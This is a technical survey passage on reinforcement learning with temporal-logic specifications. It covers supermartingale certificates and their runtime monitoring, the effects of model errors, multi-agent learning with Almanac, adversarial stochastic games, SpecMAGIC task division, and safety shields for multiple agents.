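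Reinforcement learning may help with that. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy's value function can supply the certificate if the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the reward suits the formula, and some expected waiting times are bounded. Suppose the charging robot receives a reward of 1 at the charger, and γ is 0.9. The value is then about 3.79 at the charger and 3.10 in the yard. Subtracting these from the largest possible value, 10, gives a function that falls by about 0.34 on average when the robot creeps.

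The researchers confirmed the theorem on small grid worlds, where they could compute the values exactly and compare the results with PRISM's. A neural network would only approximate the values, so a program would still have to check the conditions.

### When the model or the labels are wrong

Proofs from model checkers and certificates hold for the model, which may differ from the real world. In the bridge study, Gross warns that most of the transition probabilities are invented, so the 3.5% failure probability does not apply to any real bridge.

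A deadline limits the effect of small errors in the model. If the model assigns at most a fraction e of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, the computed probability of satisfying the specification within H steps is off by at most eH. For example, an error of 0.0001 per step changes the probability for a 200-step task by at most 0.02. There is no such limit without a deadline. In the charging robot example, an overlooked one-in-a-million chance of a fall can reduce the satisfaction probability from 0.9 to 0.

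Labels can be wrong even if the transition probabilities are right. Suppose the map labels a spot just beside the charger as *charger*. A policy that parks the robot there provably satisfies G F *charger* in the model, but the real robot runs out of power. The bridge model has a similar weakness because it treats inspectors' ratings as the true condition of each bridge. Gross cites studies in which inspectors' ratings of the same component differed by several points on the ten-point scale, and notes that routine inspections can miss internal corrosion.

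A certificate can remain valid even if the model is slightly wrong. In the corridor, V still falls on average as long as the robot moves toward the target with probability above ⅔. If the floor is more slippery than expected and this probability is 0.7 instead of 0.75, the 98% guarantee still holds. If it is 0.6, V is no longer a certificate, and the true success probability is about 95%.

An engineer can also watch for such changes after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that observes a single run. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that V will fall by less than the certificate requires. It raises an alarm if its balance reaches 20. While the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make money on average, so by the gambler's argument the probability of a false alarm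 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

The monitor detects large changes more reliably than small ones. When the researchers weakened one controller by 20%, every version of the monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, typically after about 1,300 to 2,300 observations. When they weakened it by 5%, each version raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs. They also tested 16 neural controllers with learned certificates under changed conditions, and the best version of the monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs.

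An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but the policy may still succeed. In one of the paper's examples, a robot climbing toward a target slips more often on part of the slope than it does in the model. This violates the certificate's condition there, but if the slope is gentle, the robot still reaches the target with probability 1. Conversely, a robot can fall into a pit long before the monitor has enough evidence for an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the alarms to trigger a shield or a repair of the policy.

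## What changes when several agents learn together?

When several agents share an environment, the next state depends on what all of them do. Researchers model this as a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a probability T(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) of moving from s to s′ when the agents simultaneously take actions a₁, …, aₙ. A joint policy, which consists of one policy for each agent, turns the game into a Markov chain, so the satisfaction probability of a formula has the same meaning as before.

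If a central controller chooses every agent's action, the game is an MDP with combined actions, and the theorems of the earlier sections apply to it. But this MDP grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each robot has ten possible positions, four actions and its own formula with a three-state automaton:

| Robots | Joint positions | Joint actions | Product states | Entries in a Q-learning table |
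|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 900 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,024 | 24.3 million | about 25 billion |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 1 million | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 6 × 10²⁰ |

The smallest transition probability, p_min, also shrinks. If each of ten robots slips independently with probability 0.1, all ten slip at once with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and a learner that relies on p_min has to allow for transitions that rare.

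### Why each agent's environment keeps changing

Designers therefore often let each agent learn its own policy. The other agents are then part of each agent's environment, which changes as they learn.

Suppose two robots carry a table and each heads for either the north door or the south door. If both choose north, they get through with probability 0.9, and if both choose south, with probability 0.6. If they choose different doors, they drop the table. Let q be the probability that robot 2 chooses north. Robot 1 then succeeds with probability 0.9q if it goes north and 0.6(1 − q) if it goes south. If q is 0.3, these probabilities are 0.27 and 0.42, so robot 1 learns to go south. If robot 2 later switched to always going north, they would become 0.9 for north and 0 for south.

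The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes fixed transition probabilities, which give each estimate a correct value to converge to. Here the correct value changes with q while robot 1 is still learning. The robots may never settle. Suppose robot 1 starts with north and robot 2 with south, and after each attempt both switch to the best reply to the other's last choice. They then swap doors every time and always drop the table.

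### Equilibrium and team optimum

A policy is a best response if the agent cannot do better while the other agents keep their policies. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every agent uses a memoryless policy that is a best response from every state. A joint policy is team-optimal if no other joint policy gives the team a better result.

Going north together is an equilibrium and is optimal for the team. Going south together is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switched direction alone would cause them to drop the table. In a third equilibrium, each robot independently chooses north 40% of the time, and they succeed with probability only 0.36.

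What counts as a good result depends on how the designer assigns the formulas. The agents may share one formula, as the two robots do. They may have several formulas, weighted by the designer. Or they may be opponents, with one trying to satisfy a formula and another trying to stop it from being satisfied.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021) consider teams in which all agents maximise the same weighted sum, Σ wⱼ Pr(φⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight of formula φⱼ and Pr(φⱼ) is the probability of satisfying it. The agents therefore share one objective even when they have separate formulas.

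Maximising this weighted sum does not necessarily maximise the probability of satisfying all the formulas together. Suppose two formulas each require reaching a different goal. One joint action reaches both goals with probability 0.4 and otherwise reaches neither. Another always reaches exactly one goal, with each equally likely. If the weights add up to 1, the second action has the higher weighted sum, 0.5 against 0.4, but it never satisfies both formulas.

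Weights also let the team trade safety for progress. With equal weights on "never collide" and "deliver the parcel", a team that always delivers but collides in 20% of runs scores 0.9, while one that never collides but delivers in 70% of runs scores 0.85.

### Almanac's product game and rewards

Hammond and colleagues' algorithm, Almanac (Automaton/Logic Multi-Agent Natural Actor-Critic), translates each formula into its own LDBA and lets the agents move through the product of the game and all the automata. A product state (s, q₁, …, qₘ) records the state of the game and the progress on each of the m formulas. A game with 100 states and four formulas, each with a three-state automaton, has 8,100 product states, but the program never builds the whole product.

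Each formula belongs to a group of agents, and any agent in the group can take the ε-action that makes the automaton jump. (If two of them jump to different targets at once, the definition gives both outcomes probability 1, so an implementation needs a rule for breaking ties.)

For each formula, Almanac uses the same rewards as the 2023 scheme described earlier, which discounts only at accepting states (here by a factor γ_V) and so ignores delay. Hammond and colleagues prove that some γ_V below 1 makes the best joint policy for these rewards optimal for the weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities. Let a be the highest possible weighted sum and b that of a worse policy. The proof requires

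γ_V > ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^(1/f),

where f is the largest number of accepting visits on any run that violates a formula. With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and f = 100, γ_V must exceed about 0.993.

In many games f is infinite. The charging robot that dashes in the yard, for example, can return to the charger any number of times before it falls. When f is infinite, the proof gives no γ_V below 1. The conclusion still holds in finite games, because Hahn and colleagues' single-agent argument uses only the expected number of such visits, which is finite.

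### Updates that wait for a reward

When the discount factor is exactly 1, the Bellman equation can have wrong solutions, and Hammond and colleagues show how a few lucky tries can lead Q-learning to one of them. In their example, action a leaves the agent where it is, and action b leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise. With γ_V = 0.9, the correct value of both actions is 1, because an agent that takes a can still take b later.

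Suppose the first two tries of action b succeed. The estimate for b rises to 1.45. If the agent then takes action a five times, each update copies part of this value into the estimate for a, which reaches 1.036. Further tries of b bring its estimate back down to 1, but nothing can lower the estimate for a, because its update uses the highest estimate in the same state. The learned policy therefore takes action a forever and never reaches the goal.

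Almanac avoids this by delaying its updates. It keeps a list of the states visited since the last reward and updates their estimates only when the next reward arrives or when the next state has an estimated value of 0. Every update then either includes the factor γ_V, which shrinks errors, or uses a value of 0.

Because these estimates ignore delay, Almanac also learns a second set with an ordinary discount factor. It uses the second set only to choose the faster of two joint policies that satisfy the formulas equally well.

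### Learning at several speeds

Almanac has a critic, which estimates the value of the current joint policy, and an actor for each agent, which improves that agent's policy. It runs the parts of the algorithm at different speeds to keep the critic's target from moving. The critic learns fastest. Each agent estimates a natural gradient more slowly. This gradient is a direction of improvement that doesn't depend on how the program represents the policy. The policies change only in an outer loop, after the gradient estimates have converged, so the agents face a fixed Markov chain during the inner loop.

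The learning rates meet the two conditions of the Q-learning theorem. The proof also relies on a separation of speeds, so the ratio of each slower inner-loop rate to the next faster one must tend to zero. For example, the critic's rate after t steps could be t^(−0.6) and the next slower rate could be t^(−0.7). Their ratio, t^(−0.1), shrinks very slowly. It is still about 0.25 after a million steps and falls to 0.01 only after 10²⁰ steps.

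### What the theorem promises

Under eight conditions and with a suitable γ_V, the theorem states that, as training continues forever, Almanac converges to within

Σ wⱼ √eⱼ · Mⱼ / ((1 − γ_V) Pⱼ)

of an optimum. Here eⱼ measures how badly the chosen kind of policy can represent the best update for formula j. Mⱼ is the largest expected number of steps between accepting visits on runs that satisfy the formula, and Pⱼ is the probability that an optimal joint policy satisfies it. If eⱼ is 0 for every formula, which can hold for a table or a sufficiently large network, the whole expression is 0.

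Which optimum the agents approach depends on what each of them stores. With local policies, each agent stores only its own policy, and the joint policy converges to an equilibrium, so the two robots with the table could end up always using the south door. With global policies, every agent stores the entire joint policy. All agents use the same random seed, so each draws the same joint action and carries out its own part. They converge to the team optimum, which for the robots is the north door. Global policies need much more memory. For ten agents with four actions each, all the local policies together need 40 probabilities per state, while a global policy needs about a million.

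The bound can be loose when eⱼ is not 0. For one formula with e = 0.0001, M = 10, P = 0.9 and γ_V = 0.99, it is about 11, although a satisfaction probability cannot exceed 1. The proof bounds the shortfall in value, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ_V) = 100, so a bound of 11 corresponds to about 0.11 in satisfaction probability, plus the error due to γ_V.

The theorem relies on two limits, since it concerns infinitely many policy updates and assumes that the inner loop has converged before each one. A real program has to stop the inner loop early. The proof also bounds an average over all the policies used in training, weighted by the learning rate. As with average regret, this average can approach the optimum even if training keeps producing occasional bad policies forever. For local policies, the last step of the proof is especially brief, and it compares each agent with its best response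 to the others although the others are still changing.

### The eight conditions

Hammond and colleagues take conditions 1–4 from earlier work on actor-critic algorithms and 5–8 from work on natural gradients.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The states and actions are finite in number, and the rewards are bounded |
| 2 | Under every joint policy the program can represent, the product chain is irreducible: the agents can get from any product state to any other |
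| 3 | Each policy changes smoothly with its parameters |
| 4 | The critic's features are independent of one another, number no more than the game states, and cannot combine to give every product state the same value |
| 5 | The error in representing the best update has a fixed upper limit |
| 6 | The gradient of the policy's logarithm does not change too abruptly |
| 7 | The initial distribution covers the states and actions that matter well enough |
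| 8 | Every agent starts by choosing its actions uniformly at random |

Conditions 1, 3 and 8 are easy to check. Condition 6 depends on the type of policy, while 5 and 7 also depend on the unknown game. Condition 4, read literally, excludes a critic with a separate entry for each product state, because setting all entries to 1 gives every state the same value. But Hammond and colleagues say their setting includes such tables. The restriction probably comes from average-reward methods, which determine values only up to a constant.

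### Can the product chain be irreducible?

Condition 2 is the hardest to meet, because an LDBA never returns from its accepting part to its initial part. In the automaton for F G a, for instance, the agents can never return to "undecided" after jumping to "committed", so the product is not irreducible. The charging robot's automaton has no free jumps, but its product is not irreducible either, because the automaton can never leave "failed".

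Some formulas, such as G F *charger*, can meet the condition. Its automaton can switch between its states forever, so the product is irreducible if the agents can always get from any state of the game to any other. But a run of a finite irreducible chain visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, including the accepting ones, so every joint policy already satisfies the formula with probability 1 and there is nothing to optimise. The same holds for several formulas.

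Hammond and colleagues clearly have harder problems in mind, because part of their proof deals with runs that end in a region without accepting states. An irreducible chain with accepting states has no such region.

Resets may solve this problem. After each step, Almanac has a fixed probability p of ending the episode and returning the agents to an initial state. If their policies give every action positive probability, the agents keep returning to every product state reachable from the start. The process that generates the training data is therefore irreducible on those states, even though a run without resets is not. Condition 2 is perhaps best read as referring to the process with resets, but the critic's convergence proof does not cover resets.

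Resets also interfere with the delayed updates, because the algorithm empties its list of waiting states at the start of each episode. Suppose p is 0.01. From some state, half of the runs enter a dead end at the next step, and the other half reach an accepting state after 200 steps. Every run that enters the dead end leads to an update, but only about 13.5% of the others last long enough to do so. Successes then make up about 12% of the updates instead of 50%. The resets bring back the preference for speed that the discount scheme was meant to remove.

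Dead ends are also difficult because agents never receive a reward there, so the algorithm updates their estimates only if those estimates are exactly 0. Estimates stored in a table that starts at 0 stay correct. But if the critic shares weights between states, updates elsewhere can push a dead end's estimate above 0, and the agents' experience in the dead end may never correct it.

### How far Almanac was from the optimum

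Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on random games with up to five agents and one or two formulas. For each combination, they generated ten games, ran the algorithm for 5,000 episodes and exported the learned policies to the model checker PRISM. They then measured how far the weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities fell short of the best possible. The average error per combination ranged from 0.01 to 0.54.

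The table below gives the mean of these errors over all game sizes, and the largest game that PRISM could check with 16 GB of memory and 12 hours of computing time.

| Agents | Mean error, one formula | Largest game checked | Mean error, two formulas | Largest game checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 512 states | 0.15 | 512 states |
| 2 | 0.29 | 512 states | 0.16 | 256 states |
| 3 | 0.23 | 256 states | 0.24 | 128 states |
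| 4 | 0.24 | 256 states | 0.21 | 32 states |
| 5 | 0.18 | 128 states | 0.24 | 32 states |

The mean error over all 75 combinations is 0.21, which is large for an error in a probability. The errors do not grow steadily with the number of agents or states, and the largest, 0.54, occurred with two agents in games of two states. Even a single agent was off by about 0.16 on average, so other agents explain only part of the error. The results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't bound the error at episode 5,000. They are also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the error of agents that act at random.

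### Learning against an opponent

If the other agent is an opponent, the designer can aim for the best worst-case result. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which a controller chooses the action in some states and an adversary chooses it in the others. The controller looks for a strategy that maximises the probability of satisfying the specification against the most harmful adversary.

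Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, give an example with the formula F G *charging*. A robot at an entrance can go down, which is certain to take it to a charging station eventually. But the adversary can repeatedly move it away, so the satisfaction probability is 0. If the robot goes up instead, it gets stuck at the charger with probability 0.1. The adversary cannot move a stuck robot, so going up guarantees a satisfaction probability of 0.1, the best the robot can do.

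LDBAs do not work in such games. Suppose an adversary can unplug a robot once, for one step, at any time. The robot satisfies F G *charging* whatever the adversary does. But with the LDBA for this formula, the adversary can wait until the automaton jumps to "committed" and then unplug the robot, which sends the automaton to "failed". If the automaton never jumps, it also rejects the run. The product game therefore gives the formula a probability of 0, although its true probability is 1.

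The 2020 method therefore uses a deterministic Rabin automaton. For a single pair (A, R), it applies the two-discount scheme with A as the accepting states and γ_A as their discount factor. It gives the states in R no reward and a third, even lower discount factor, γ_R.

With γ_A = 0.999 and γ_R = 0.97, a run that stays in A has value 1, while a run that alternates between A and R forever has value about 0.03. As all three factors approach 1 at suitably different rates, the value of every pair of strategies approaches the probability that the pair satisfies the specification.

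The minimax-Q algorithm can learn the best strategy for fixed discount factors. It works like Q-learning but uses the lowest estimate, rather than the highest, in states where the adversary moves. It converges even with two players because the worst-case value doesn't depend on their current strategies. But convergence requires both players to try every action in every state infinitely often. An adversary that withheld an attack until after training would violate this requirement.

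For automata with several Rabin pairs, the 2020 method gives only a lower bound on the best satisfaction probability. The 2021 method removes this restriction by using deterministic parity automata, which exist for every LTL formula. Each transition in a parity automaton has a number, and the automaton accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. For F G a, a transition gets the number 1 if a holds and 2 if it does not.

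PAC algorithms also exist for such games, but they need extra knowledge, as in the single-agent case. Bozkurt and colleagues describe one from 2016 that requires the set of possible transitions, a formula with a deterministic Büchi automaton, and a strategy that satisfies the formula with probability 1.

In the doctoral thesis *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt (2024) acknowledges that worst-case controllers can be overly cautious. Bozkurt also notes that these two-player games are more restrictive than games in which agents act at the same time and have partly conflicting goals.

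### Dividing the task among the agents

León and Belardinelli extended reward machines to several agents in 2020. According to Hammond and colleagues, this method puts all the objectives into one reward machine and has each agent run Q-learning independently, so it has the convergence problem described above.

A single machine can also become very large. If each of ten robots has a three-stage task, one machine that tracks them all needs up to 59,049 states, while ten separate machines need 30 in total. Separate machines are enough only if completing all the parts completes the team's task. Even then, small failure rates add up. If each of three robots completes its part in 95% of joint runs, all three succeed together in at least 85% of runs, but possibly no more than that.

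*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that divide a team's specification by hand, with heuristics or by learning. Its system handles formulas that were not used in its training. Each agent gets an LTL formula, and the user can add requirements that link the agents. For example, the user can require one robot to inspect an area before another enters it, or seven of ten robots to visit a region at some point. These requirements are shorthand for LTL formulas, which can be long. The formula for the seven-robot requirement has to list all 120 possible groups of seven.

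A central planner breaks each formula into subtasks of the form "reach this while avoiding that". It then builds a joint plan by random search, discarding any combination in which one formula requires what another currently forbids. A neural network carries out each agent's current subtask, using only that agent's own observations. The planner makes a new plan whenever the team's progress on a formula changes. It never builds the automaton for all the formulas together:

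| Agents | States of the full automaton | Nodes in the planner's search tree | Search iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 8 | 65 |
| 5 | 1,789 | 10 | 320 |
| 10 | more than 118,814 | 13 | 477 |

Guo and colleagues prove two theorems about the planner. Every plan it returns satisfies all the formulas, and if a plan exists, the planner finds one with probability approaching 1 as the search continues. The second theorem is again a limit result, but its proof gives a minimum chance of progress per iteration, which depends only on the formulas. One could therefore calculate how long to search to reach a given probability of finding a plan.

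Neither theorem covers the learned policies, so the system has no guarantee that the agents can carry out a plan. The planner tests compatibility by logic alone, so it could require a robot to be in the green and magenta regions at once, even if they don't overlap.

In the experiments, three simulated robots moved among coloured regions. When each robot had only its own formula, SpecMAGIC succeeded in 95% of runs on formulas like those used to train the baseline, ACC-MARL, and in 96% on longer ones. ACC-MARL, which has no central planner and had also struggled with much simpler tasks, succeeded in 21% and 4%, respectively. With both kinds of linking requirement added, SpecMAGIC succeeded in 91% of runs on the shorter tasks and 83% on the longer ones.

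Guo and colleagues also tested tasks that require visiting regions infinitely often. With all the linking requirements, the robots violated the specification in 16% of runs, which lasted at most 2,000 steps. If every further 2,000 steps carried the same risk, about 17% of runs would be free of violations after 20,000 steps, and the probability of satisfying the specification over an infinite run would be 0.

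### Shields for several agents

SpecMAGIC uses penalties to train its robots to avoid collisions, but the robots can still collide. A shield can prevent collisions from the first step of training, under the conditions described earlier. A central shield checks the joint action of all the agents. Its guarantee holds no matter how their policies change, so it avoids the moving-target problem. However, it is hard to scale, because on a grid with 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and four have 100 million.

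*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) compares central shields with factored shields, each of which protects one part of the environment. An agent leaves one factored shield and joins another when it crosses the border between their parts. If each shield covers a block of 25 cells and admits at most two robots at a time, it has to handle only about 625 joint positions, however many robots are elsewhere.

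With factored shields, agents in four grid worlds had no collisions and learned policies about as good as those learned under a central shield. The paper also tested teams of four agents trained with neural networks, for which a central shield was not feasible. In one environment, the agents earned about as much reward with factored shields as without. In another, the unshielded agents earned more but collided more often.

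Decentralised shielding gives each agent its own shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points to assume-guarantee reasoning, which it says had not been applied to shielding before. Each shield relies on assumptions about other agents, which those agents' shields enforce. In a line of cars, for example, each car's shield could assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than a certain limit, and keep its own car within the same limit. If each of ten cars has 100 possible states, a central shield has to cover 10²⁰ combinations, while nine shields that each cover two neighbouring cars have 90,000 in total. The guarantee holds only while every shield stays on, because a car that brakes too hard violates the assumption made by the shield of the car behind it.
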